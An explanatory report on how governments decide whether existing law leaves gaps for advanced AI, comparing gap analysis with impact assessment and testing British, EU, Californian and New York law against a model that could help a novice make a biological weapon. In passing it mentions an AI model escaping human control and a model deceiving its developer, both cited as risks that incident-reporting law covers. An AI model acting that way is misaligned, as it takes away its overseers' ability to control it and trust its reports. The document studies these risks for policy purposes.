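# How governments decide whether existing law leaves a gap for advanced AI

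## What a gap in the law is and who looks for one

Before a government writes a law for a new technology, its officials usually ask whether they need one. Many of the dangers are old ones that statutes or court decisions already cover. Even when existing law doesn't cover a danger, a new rule costs money to obey and enforce, and it may not improve safety enough to justify the expense. Governments in Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States are now asking whether they need new laws for advanced AI. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that developers build on them.

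A *gap* in the law is a harm that a government wants to prevent and that no legal duty, power or remedy effectively reaches. A gap can remain even after a parliament has forbidden an act, if nobody can detect the breach or no regulator has the power to do anything about it. A statute can also cover AI without mentioning it. Fraud law, for example, applies to a swindler who writes his letters with a language model.

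### Two questions that people run together

Lawyers take the lead in deciding whether existing law covers a harm. They use a *gap analysis*, a structured check of existing law against a list of harms, to find those it does not cover. Economists take the lead in judging whether a new rule is worth its cost, usually with a *regulatory impact assessment*, an official study that compares the costs and benefits of a proposed rule with those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. They need an actual proposal before they can begin, and a *baseline*, an account of what they expect to happen if the government makes no new rule.

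Existing law can leave a gap that is not worth filling. A harm may fall outside every statute and still be too small, or too expensive to prevent, to justify a new one. A finding that a new rule would cost more than it saves shows at most that the government would do better to leave the gap, not that existing law is adequate. A minister who calls existing law sufficient may mean that it covers the harm or only that a new law is not worthwhile.

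The two studies do inform each other. Suppose a type of AI-assisted fraud would ruin 100 people a year if no law covered it, and existing law, decently enforced, saves 60 of them. A new rule that would save 30 of the remaining 40 has a benefit of 30. An assessor who skipped the gap analysis and used a baseline with no law at all might credit the rule with saving 90.

In its inquiry report *Harnessing data and digital technology*, Australia's Productivity Commission (2025), which advises the national government on economic policy, says officials should first ask where gaps might lie, then whether they can close them by clarifying or amending existing law or by strengthening regulators. Only then should they consider new laws, which should bring net benefits compared with "real-world counterfactuals". Critics of the Commission also separate the search for gaps from the assessment of costs and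 benefits. In *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) asked for a quick gap analysis and a cost-benefit analysis of three broad approaches to regulating AI.

### Who does the work

The ministry or regulator that already administers a law usually does the gap analysis, since its staff know how that law works in practice. The Productivity Commission recommended this arrangement, and by December 2025 it knew of three Australian bodies that had finished a review: the Treasury, the health department and the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices.

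Law reform bodies can examine questions that span several ministries. The Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, intended its discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* to help identify the areas most in need of reform. The paper, published in July 2025, covers private, public and criminal law, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. It raises, among other problems, cases in which an autonomous system does damage and no person or company is liable.

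In July 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began examining whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. Its twelve members, drawn equally from the two Houses, can require documents and examine witnesses. They took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's September report, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. A committee can identify a gap without having to estimate what a remedy would cost, but it cannot make the government adopt one. Ministers had two months to reply. The campaign group Privacy International wrote in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed with no commitments.

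Impact assessment involves different bodies. The ministry that wants the rule normally writes the assessment, and a regulatory review office checks it. This office is the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs in Washington, the Office of Impact Analysis in Canberra, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board in Brussels. Productivity commissions fall between the two groups because they examine the law as it is but also consider the economic costs of changing it.

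### Why advanced AI is hard to place

Much of the law that applies to AI is organized by activity, with separate regulators for banks and medical devices, for example. Older AI systems fitted this scheme fairly well because each did one job. A tool that scores loan applicants falls under lending law, and an evaluator can test it by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general-purpose model does not fit this scheme. The same model may screen job applicants, write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code. Each use carries its own risks (bias, unsuitable content, invented legal citations, security holes), and no single test can show how the model will perform in all of them.

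The developer may also be abroad. The Productivity Commission noted that much of the AI Australians use is imported. A regulator in Canberra can reach a local hospital or bank far more easily than the foreign company that trained the model. In February 2026, technology executives told British MPs and peers that international regulation was essential because AI crosses borders, as Computer Weekly reported in *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. The jurisdictional problem is real, although companies also have an interest in meeting a single set of rules.

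A gap analysis describes how well the law fits the models of a particular year. If next year's models can do something new, the list of harms the analysis started from will be out of date, even though the law hasn't changed. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took fourteen months from launch to report, and its members conceded that there had been many high-profile developments since they stopped taking evidence.

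### Before the harm and after it

Lawyers distinguish rules by when they take effect. A *preventive duty* is a legal obligation that applies before harm occurs. In Australia, for example, an importer may not bring in a model of car until it meets the national design rules, whether or not anyone has been hurt in one. An *after-the-fact remedy* is a legal consequence that follows harm, such as damages or prosecution. If a faulty kettle burns someone in Britain, that person can claim compensation under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

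The second sort of rule also helps prevent some harm, because a company that expects to pay for burns will make its kettles more carefully. How carefully depends on whether victims can win their claims. The Law Commission observes in *Product liability*, a consultation that runs from October 2026 to January 2027, that claimants may struggle to prove defect and causation, particularly in technically complex cases. It provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, and to let courts presume a defect where the evidential difficulties are exceptional, unless the producer shows otherwise. If Parliament adopted these proposals, the law would cover more AI harms without requiring any new tests before release.

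*Technology-neutral law* regulates conduct or outcomes whatever technology is used. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks discrimination law, whether a manager or software did the sorting. The Productivity Commission favours such law because it still applies when technology changes and leaves no loophole for doing the same harm by other means. The Commission also concedes that neutral law has limits. Australia has design rules specifically for vehicles because the government judged that neutral law would not do enough about dangerous defects.

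Another weakness of neutral law is that somebody has to notice the breach. An applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to complain about it. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that the systems are so opaque that the cause of a result may stay hidden. In such cases, the gap is in the enforcement of an existing duty.

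### Three positions

The Productivity Commission holds that AI-specific law should be a last resort, for cases where regulators cannot adapt existing law and technology-neutral rules would be unworkable or too weak. Untested law creates uncertainty until courts have interpreted it, and uncertain firms put off investing. As evidence, the Commission cites research on the EU's data protection regulation that found technology venture investment in Europe fell by 24% relative to the United States. It acknowledges that most of the evidence is short-term and that the estimates could be too high or too low. The comparison is also limited because that regulation applies to almost every business that handles personal data, whereas a rule for the developers of the most capable models would apply to a small number of very large companies.

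In *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an opinion piece for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, Chisholm (2026) argues for relying on courts because judges learn from real disputes and the law they make adjusts as cases come in. His example is a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. Existing law covered the harm, and the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. But a refund error is very easy to put right. Chisholm leaves room for rules that apply before anyone is hurt, if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law falls short and fit the remedy to it.

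Others want new law because no sector regulator is responsible for general-purpose models themselves. This complaint is strongest in Britain, where oversight of AI is spread across the sector regulators, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *AI regulation in the UK*. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that British law applies to AI mainly when it is deployed, and so burdens users more than designers. Regulators have no power to test a system before release or to stop the release. The government's AI Security Institute does test models, but it has no statutory power and relies on developers to co-operate voluntarily. Ritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that if the institute's staff found a serious danger, they could advise the developer but not compel it to act.

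The proposed remedies vary in breadth. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a dedicated regulator that can demand access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper on the British approach, proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development.

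Wang and colleagues give the best reason to hesitate. Hiring and story-writing share no common danger, so a rule that covers the model behind both can be based on little except technical measurements, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are poor predictors of harm. They would rather regulate uses and everyone in the chain that leads to a harm. This seems right for hiring or lending, where a regulator with the relevant expertise already exists. It is less convincing for the dangers on Ritchie's list, which include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that escapes human control, in which case there may be no user to regulate.

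A third group would act before there is proof, because some harms, such as an epidemic, cannot be undone the way a court can order an airline to pay a refund. Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, applied similar reasoning to less extreme harms when he said that protection could not wait until the risks had become real. Davis and colleagues add that governments that wait end up legislating badly in the middle of a crisis, and they cite Australian experience with cybersecurity, online safety and social media.

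Chisholm replies that many feared harms never arrive and that those that do are often ones few people foresaw, so an early rule may well guard against the wrong thing. He also points out that delay can cause irreversible harm, since patients who die waiting for a drug that regulators have held up are lost as permanently as those a bad drug kills, though their deaths are harder to see. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot settle whether to regulate early. The decision also depends on how large the permanent loss might be on each side and whether the proposed rule would prevent it.

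These camps overlap. Davis and colleagues, for example, prefer technology-neutral law by default but also want an economy-wide statute for high-risk AI. The camps disagree largely about who must prove what before the government acts, and legislatures have not settled on one answer. The Productivity Commission reported in December 2025 that jurisdictions with broad AI-specific laws produced about 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while those that had passed no AI-specific law produced about 49%.

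### One name for several exercises

Nearly everyone in this debate is willing to ask for a gap analysis, but they disagree about what one is. The Therapeutic Goods Administration reviewed the legislation it administers for provisions that AI might strain. It found the framework "largely appropriate", though many of its individual findings called for further review. The Productivity Commission recommends this review as a template and wants similar reviews, agency by agency, across most of civil and criminal law, finished before work on broader legislation goes ahead. Davis and colleagues call a review of the entire body of law a "Herculean task" and unnecessary. They would start with the most serious AI harms and check only the law that bears on those, while work on broader legislation proceeds.

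The Joint Committee on Human Rights organised its critique into problems before, during and after a system's deployment. The term "gap analysis" has also been used more loosely, for an opinion survey. InnovationAus, an Australian technology news outlet, reported one in which dozens of experts judged existing regulation "inadequate" for the emerging risks of general-purpose models.

The verdicts "largely appropriate" and "inadequate" answer different questions, so they need not contradict each other. A reviewer who starts from a medicines statute will find the clauses that need amending but miss harms that no statute covers. Starting from a list of harms reveals those gaps, but the results depend on who wrote the list. A survey of specialists can help a reviewer decide where to look, but it records only what they believe, so someone must still read the law.

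Whichever method they choose, officials follow the same steps. They work out which laws cover which harms and gather evidence that the apparent gaps are real. They then draw up options, including leaving the law as it is, and assess what each would cost and achieve. They need to assess very unlikely but very large disasters separately, because forecasts based on ordinary years barely account for them. Ministers then decide, and someone has to check later whether the decision still suits the technology.

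## Checking existing law against a specific AI risk

Officials who check existing law against a danger are in effect filling in a table, with a row for each law that might cover the harm and a column for each question about how that law works. Most mistakes come from building the table around the wrong thing or accepting a vague answer.

### Choosing where to start

An analyst can start from a statute, a sector, an actor or a harm, and what she is likely to miss depends on which she chooses. A review that starts from a statute, as the Therapeutic Goods Administration's did, misses harms that no statute covers. One that starts from a sector misses anything that doesn't belong to a single sector, including general-purpose models.

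An analyst who starts from an actor, such as the developer, collects everything the law requires of that company. This is a good way to find duties that overlap or contradict each other, but it leaves out what other people could do. If the law already requires suppliers of laboratory materials to check their customers, it covers part of the danger, but a list of the developer's duties will not show that.

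In *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, examines concerns about AI one at a time, including copyright, fraud, cyberattacks and physical safety, and concludes that many of them need no immediate regulation. An analyst working this way can overlook a cause that several harms share. If poor testing causes twenty different harms, each may look too small on its own to justify a rule on testing. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) discuss the case for regulating AI as a technology and not only in its particular applications.

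A missed gap matters most when a danger has very large consequences, so the harm is still the best place to start. The analyst can correct for part of this approach's weakness by listing, under each harm, everyone who could interrupt it. This fits Wang and colleagues' preference for regulating the whole chain that leads to a harm.

She also has to describe the harm narrowly. Almost every law applies to some kind of "AI misuse", so a table built on that phrase will seem to show few gaps. If the harm is instead that a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, she can answer most of the questions with yes or no.

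### What to record about each law

The analyst next lists the laws that might apply to the harm. For each law, the analyst records the legal duty, the *duty holder* (the person or company that the law makes responsible for preventing or repairing the harm), when the duty applies, whether it covers foreign developers, what power the authorities have to obtain information, the penalty, and who enforces the law.

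The analyst should describe the legal duty with a specific verb, because testing a model, describing the tests and acting on the results are different duties. People who skip this step tend to write only that a law "covers AI safety." She should be equally precise about who holds the duty, since a law may bind the person who misuses a product but not its maker.

The timing of the duty separates preventive duties from after-the-fact remedies. The remaining entries show whether anyone could enforce the duty effectively. A regulator who cannot demand test results will rarely learn that a company has ignored them. A penalty that would ruin a small firm may be negligible to a large one. If only victims can enforce the duty, nobody can act until someone has been harmed.

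### Naming what is missing

An empty or weak entry is a provisional finding, and the analyst still has to identify the type of defect. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses sorted the legal problems that follow a new technology into four types. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez later adapted her scheme to AI, calling the types novelty, uncertainty, targeting and obsolescence.

*Novelty* means that a technology has made possible conduct that needs its own rule. Nobody needed a law for vehicles on fixed track before railways existed. But the absence of a rule that mentions a technology does not prove novelty. Bennett Moses recalls a Vermont justice of the peace whom the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked for thinking he could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. He could have applied the ordinary law of property or contract.

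*Uncertainty* means that lawyers cannot tell how an existing rule applies. For example, in vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to bear a child and another to be its genetic mother, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" no longer had a clear meaning.

A rule has a *targeting* problem when its wording no longer matches its purpose, so that it catches harmless conduct or misses harmful conduct. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers who had a disability. On the Supreme Court's reading it did not protect a healthy worker whose genetic test predicted one, although an employer might reject both for much the same reason. (Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008.)

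Bennett Moses identifies three causes of *obsolescence*. People may stop doing what a rule regulates, as happened with a 1992 American statute written for digital copying on tape when copying moved to the internet. The facts that justified the rule may change. Or technology may make the rule too expensive to enforce, as radar detectors do for speed limits.

The labels are useful because they suggest different remedies. Guidance from a regulator or a court ruling may resolve an uncertainty. A badly targeted rule usually needs an amendment, and an obsolete one needs repeal or replacement. Only novelty directly suggests the need for a new law, so a long list of uncertainties is weak evidence that a country needs an AI statute.

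Bennett Moses also argues for repeating the check even where the law is technology-neutral, because such law can still fit a new technology badly. For example, a government that requires anti-lock brakes in every car could make the rule more neutral by requiring a maximum stopping distance instead. But that would still exclude a future car that brakes poorly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A rule general enough to treat every future invention fairly would have to be something like "act so as to preserve human life", which is too vague for an engineer to design a car from.

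*Lack of enforcement* belongs in the table as a separate finding. Bennett Moses's scheme covers it only when the technology has raised the cost of enforcement. If a sound rule fails because the regulator lacks money or powers, rewriting the rule would not help.

### What Gutierrez found

Gutierrez, a fellow in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school, applied the adapted scheme to the academic literature on AI and American regulation. He searched four databases in the hard and social sciences and found 5,240 candidate articles. Screening left 241, published between 1976 and February 2018. In these he identified 50 gaps that AI had caused or was likely to cause.

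Uncertainty accounted for 21 of the 50 gaps (42%) summarized in Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* In one example, scholars argued that several American systems met the Defense Department's 2012 definition of autonomous weapons, while the government maintained that no such weapons existed yet.

Another 13 gaps (26%) were targeting problems. Colorado's drink-driving law, for instance, appeared to treat a drunk passenger in a fully autonomous car as the driver. Another 10 (20%) were cases of obsolescence, including a Californian car insurance discount for safe drivers, which serves little purpose if the car drives itself.

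The remaining six gaps, or 12%, were novel. One involved medical software that keeps learning from patients, which the Food and Drug Administration could hardly validate in an ordinary randomised trial. Even here, Gutierrez thought regulators could adapt existing standards. He concluded that American policy was fairly well placed to withstand the challenges of AI without an overhaul.

His review is useful evidence against the assumption that every new technology outpaces the law, but it can't show that the law has kept pace with advanced AI. The literature he searched predates modern language models, and most of his published examples involve a machine that does one task, such as driving a car or reading an X-ray. He acknowledged that later methods and applications might change the result.

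His percentages also count every problem equally, regardless of severity. An insurance discount that no longer serves a purpose and a weapon that nobody can classify each contribute 2%. If a country had 49 trivial gaps and one that might kill thousands of people, a review of this kind would report that 98% of its problems were minor. The percentages also depend on what academics chose to write about, and legal scholars are probably drawn to puzzles of classification.

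### A model that could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a large company in California has trained a general-purpose model that it plans to sell worldwide. Before release, its staff test the model and find that it would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody outside the company knows. Did any law require the test? Does any law now require the company to tell anyone, or to hold the model back?

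The table below shows the legal position in December 2026. The California entries are based on the text of the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The New York entries are based on the New York State Senate's copy of the final bill for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

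| Law | Legal duty | Duty holder | When it applies | Foreign developers | Power to obtain information | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons offences (UK, US) | Not to make, acquire or keep such a weapon | Anyone | From the attempt onwards | Only where the offence extends to acts abroad | Criminal investigation, on suspicion | Life imprisonment | Police and prosecutors |
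| EU product liability directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | To compensate people whom a defective product injures | Manufacturer, or importer | After injury | Yes, through the importer or a representative | Courts can order disclosure of evidence | Damages | Injured people |
| Export control (UK, EU, US) | To get a licence before sending abroad listed items, or items known to be meant for a weapon | Exporter | Before the transfer | Partly | Licence applications, records, inspections | Fines and prison | Licensing and customs authorities |
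| EU AI Act | To evaluate the most capable models and reduce their systemic risks | Model provider | Before the model enters the EU market, and afterwards | Yes, if they supply the EU | Commission can demand documents and test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | To publish and follow a safety framework, and to summarise risk assessments | Developer with revenue above $500m and a model above 10^26 operations | Framework continuously, summary by release | No territorial test in the definitions | Mandatory reports | $1m per violation | State attorney general |
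| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, plus a registration statement | As in California | As in California | Yes, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Mandatory reports, plus rules from a new office | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | State attorney general and the new office |

Of these laws, only the EU AI Act plainly requires the test. It applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The preamble lists lower barriers to biological weapons as one such risk. But the duty depends on the company placing the model on the EU market,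 and lawyers disagree about how far the Act's research exemption covers work before that.

The National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) records that California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law regulates testing indirectly. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, a term that expressly includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. A developer that commits to a test for biological misuse in its framework therefore breaks the law if it skips the test, but a developer that makes few commitments has little to comply with. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

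California had earlier considered a firmer rule, SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The governor vetoed the bill. Wang and colleagues doubt that such a duty would have worked, because an evaluator who looks at a model in isolation cannot see how people will use it.

Whether the company must tell anyone depends largely on whether it releases the model. If it does, California requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day of release, though it may redact details that would endanger public safety. If it shelves the model, it does not have to tell the public about the finding. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of its models about every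 three months, but the danger here comes from outside users.

The finding also doesn't trigger an incident report, because an alarming test result doesn't meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition covers harm that has already occurred, theft of a model that leads to injury, loss of control that leads to injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. New York shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but uses the same definition, so the finding wouldn't trigger a report there either. An employee could still report the finding. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes a right for internal whistleblowers to sue over retaliation.

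Existing law is weakest on withholding the model. Neither American statute forbids a company from releasing a model just because it is dangerous. If the company's framework commits it to withholding a model with this capability, release would be a violation. But the company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could not lawfully describe the model as safe, because both statutes prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

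The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the replacement text omits this direct prohibition. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the remaining law as relying on transparency without prescribing technical safeguards.

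New York does add one condition that companies must meet in advance. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statute requires the statement to give only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the condition falls short of a licence. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Future rules might therefore require companies to do more.

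The EU AI Act goes furthest here too. A provider that must reduce a systemic risk and has no other way to do so has a strong legal reason not to release the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act does not explicitly forbid releasing a model with this particular capability, so much depends on whether the Commission considers the safeguards good enough.

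Export controls can block a transfer before it happens, and a government willing to use its licensing powers broadly could force a model off the market. But officials must first learn of the danger, and the rules don't require the company to look for it. The rules also fit AI poorly because their drafters had in mind goods and technical data that cross a border, while a customer abroad can question a model that never leaves its data centre. American rules generally exempt published technology and software, with the perverse result that a company could avoid the controls by putting the whole model online for anyone to download.

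Product liability works by making companies fear later claims. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article listed by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that developers in American negligence cases will argue that they could not have foreseen how an autonomous agent would cause an injury. The article proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement in favour of victims. In the biological example, the company would lose most of that defence because of its own test. Liability on its own can therefore discourage testing, since a rival that never ran the test would keep more of the defence unless a court held that failing to test was itself careless.

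### How a law can apply without preventing anything

The table lists six sets of rules that apply to AI-assisted biological weapons. The weapons offences are the most severe but the least useful against this danger, because they bind the person who makes the weapon. To convict the model's developer, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the developer knew it was helping a weapon-maker. A general awareness that somebody might misuse the model is unlikely to be enough. Prosecution also deters only people who expect to be caught and care about the consequences.

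The claim that "making such weapons is already illegal" is therefore correct about the attacker, but it doesn't address the developer, who learns of the danger first and can remove it most easily. Outside the EU, the developer's main preventive duties are to document its practices and follow them.

Several of Bennett Moses's labels apply to the same table. The weapons offences have a targeting problem, since they do not cover a company that knowingly releases a dangerous tool. Product liability is uncertain, because a model that gives an accurate answer to a question it should have refused is not obviously "defective". Export control is partly obsolete. A general duty to withhold a model because of what it can do would be new in American law. An analyst who labels each law will report four gaps, while one who labels each harm will report one. This is another reason to treat Gutierrez's percentages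 with caution.

Enforcement needs its own entry. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for the state's heavier duties, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $300 million. That company may worry more about bad publicity than about California's fine.

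The state laws also may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An analyst should note this beside the two rows for these laws.

A full row also does not establish that a law reduces the danger. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) treat the effectiveness of such measures as an open question. They asked 24 experts in the United States about it because better evidence was lacking.

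### Rules written for a different kind of AI

Some of these weaknesses come from assumptions lawmakers formed about predictive AI, which does a single task such as scoring loan applicants. Developers train a generative model on a vast body of text or images, and other people later decide how to use it. Wang and colleagues trace how rules designed for predictive systems go wrong when lawmakers apply them to generative ones.

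A bill's definition of AI can be a poor fit for its provisions. A New Mexico bill covered systems that generate content, yet required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can name the factors in a credit score, such as income and missed payments, but nobody can give a comparable list for a paragraph written by a language model. Conversely, the original RAISE bill defined AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, although its provisions on stolen models were clearly aimed at generative AI. The 2026 text has a broader definition based on outputs of any sort.

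Testing rules also assume that a system has a purpose. An evaluator who checks a credit model against past loans has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and a colleague can repeat the test. None of this holds for the biological example. Evaluators can't stage the real event, so they have to infer the danger from how the model handles related questions and tasks. Their results may change if someone rewords the questions or retrains the model on a little extra data. A statute that requires only "an evaluation" may therefore produce a much less meaningful result for biological risk than for a credit model.

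Older rules also assume that whoever builds a product knows roughly how customers will use it. The builder of a hiring tool often works with the employer who will use it, and both can foresee that it might discriminate. A generative model, however, may pass from its developer to a company that adapts it, then to another that builds it into an application, and finally to a user whom none of them has met. Courts are reluctant to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool liable for what strangers do with it, just as they would be reluctant to hold a telephone company liable for a robbery planned by phone.

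American product law covers products with parts from several suppliers through the component parts doctrine. The supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective, if combining it with the rest made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in combining them. The doctrine works for a tyre, which remains a distinct part once fitted to a car, but it works badly for an AI model that another company has retrained, because nobody can separate the original from what was added. If a third party removes a model's safeguards and an attacker then uses it, a court would have to reconstruct what each party changed and how much it mattered. The RAISE Act leaves developers free to argue that somebody else was responsible.

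Wang and colleagues would not exempt developers from responsibility, because developers are few, they control the core of the system, and everyone further down the chain depends on them. Wang and colleagues distrust rules based on technical measurements and compare them to the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which applied to one method of altering genes. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which also produced altered crops and may have carried greater risks.

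The computing threshold in the two state laws has the same weakness. A model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations falls outside both laws, however much it could help an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that developers are already getting leading results with much less computing power. California's legislature anticipated some of this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

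Even so, Wang and colleagues would accept a rule based on technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions: technology-neutral law is demonstrably impractical for the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. The biological example comes close to meeting the first condition, because the technology-neutral law on weapons binds the attacker but doesn't stop the developer from releasing the model. There is little doubt that the risk is severe. Reading statutes can't settle whether it is plausible, because that depends on how much real models add to what a novice could do without them.

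## Collecting evidence that a gap is real

An empty entry in a table of laws may be wrong because the analyst overlooked a power. The table may also miss a gap, because a power that looks strong on paper may fail the first time someone uses it. Officials can check by asking the regulators, having independent lawyers read the statutes, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry, or studying a real case in which somebody tried to use the law. (Expert surveys are better suited to estimating how likely a harm is.) Britain has recent examples of the first three methods, and the United States and the European Union have examples of the fourth.

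### What the British regulators said

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none deals only with AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned three of them. Ofcom regulates communications, including online safety. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces discrimination law in Great Britain. The committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) records their answers.

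William Malcolm of the ICO said his office had the powers it needed wherever a harm arose from processing personal data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 was about to let it also compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside technical report on its system. He conceded that general-purpose models raise open questions. For example, people have a right to have their data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained model.

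Andrew Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to keep up with AI, with about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Under the Online Safety Act it oversees an estimated 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each AI specialist. It can impose large fines. It can also ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, but nobody had yet tested that power.

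Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, thought the problem was less the commission's powers than its capacity. If an AI system seems to discriminate, the EHRC can already demand the data behind it. But its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when the government set it at the minimum the commission needed to perform its statutory functions. She put the loss at 35% over ten years, which must mean after inflation, though she expected a small rise in the coming year. The commission had meanwhile taken on new work such as gender pay gap reporting. It had recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him, and who could not have afforded to go to court without its help.

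Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, asked whether any of the three could refuse approval for a new AI product. Stephenson and Malcolm said they could not. Breeze had already explained that Ofcom's powers apply when somebody deploys AI in one of its sectors.

Regulators know better than anyone how their powers work in practice, but they think in terms of their own remits. When first asked whether any AI harms were nobody's responsibility, Breeze said none came to mind immediately, though chatbots and image generators were at the edge of Ofcom's remit. Later, when Peter Swallow MP pressed him about disinformation, he said Ofcom had no power over legal but false content unless it harms children, and he knew of no British body that had such power. Parliament had deliberately left such content out, so it is a gap only if the government now wants to prevent the harm.

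Regulators also have interests of their own. When the committee raised the idea of a dedicated AI regulator, Breeze hoped the new body would delegate to Ofcom whatever fell within Ofcom's expertise, and Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. Both may be right, but few agencies would tell Parliament that somebody else should take over their work. An official should therefore give more weight to a regulator's admission that it lacks a power than to its assurance that it has enough. Almost every agency would like more money, so a regulator's claim that it needs more funding should count for less than a statement that it has enough.

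### Telling a missing power from a missing budget

A simple way to tell whether a regulator lacks money or legal power is to imagine that its budget doubled. If it still couldn't lawfully deal with the harm, it lacks a power. With twice the staff, the EHRC could support more people like the driver under the existing Equality Act, but Ofcom could still do nothing about lawful falsehoods aimed at adults. None of the three could refuse approval for a new model, however much money it had.

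Confusing the two can make matters worse, because a new statute adds to the work of whoever has to enforce it. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), by Britain's minister for AI, recalls that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

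Officials can ask each regulator for specific evidence, which is harder to slant than a general statement about "capacity". They need to know which provision gives the regulator its power, when it last used that power, how many cases it turned down for lack of staff, and what a typical case costs. If a regulator is not using a power, officials also need to know why. Perhaps nobody has broken the rule, or the regulator cannot detect breaches, or it doubts that the power would survive a challenge in court.

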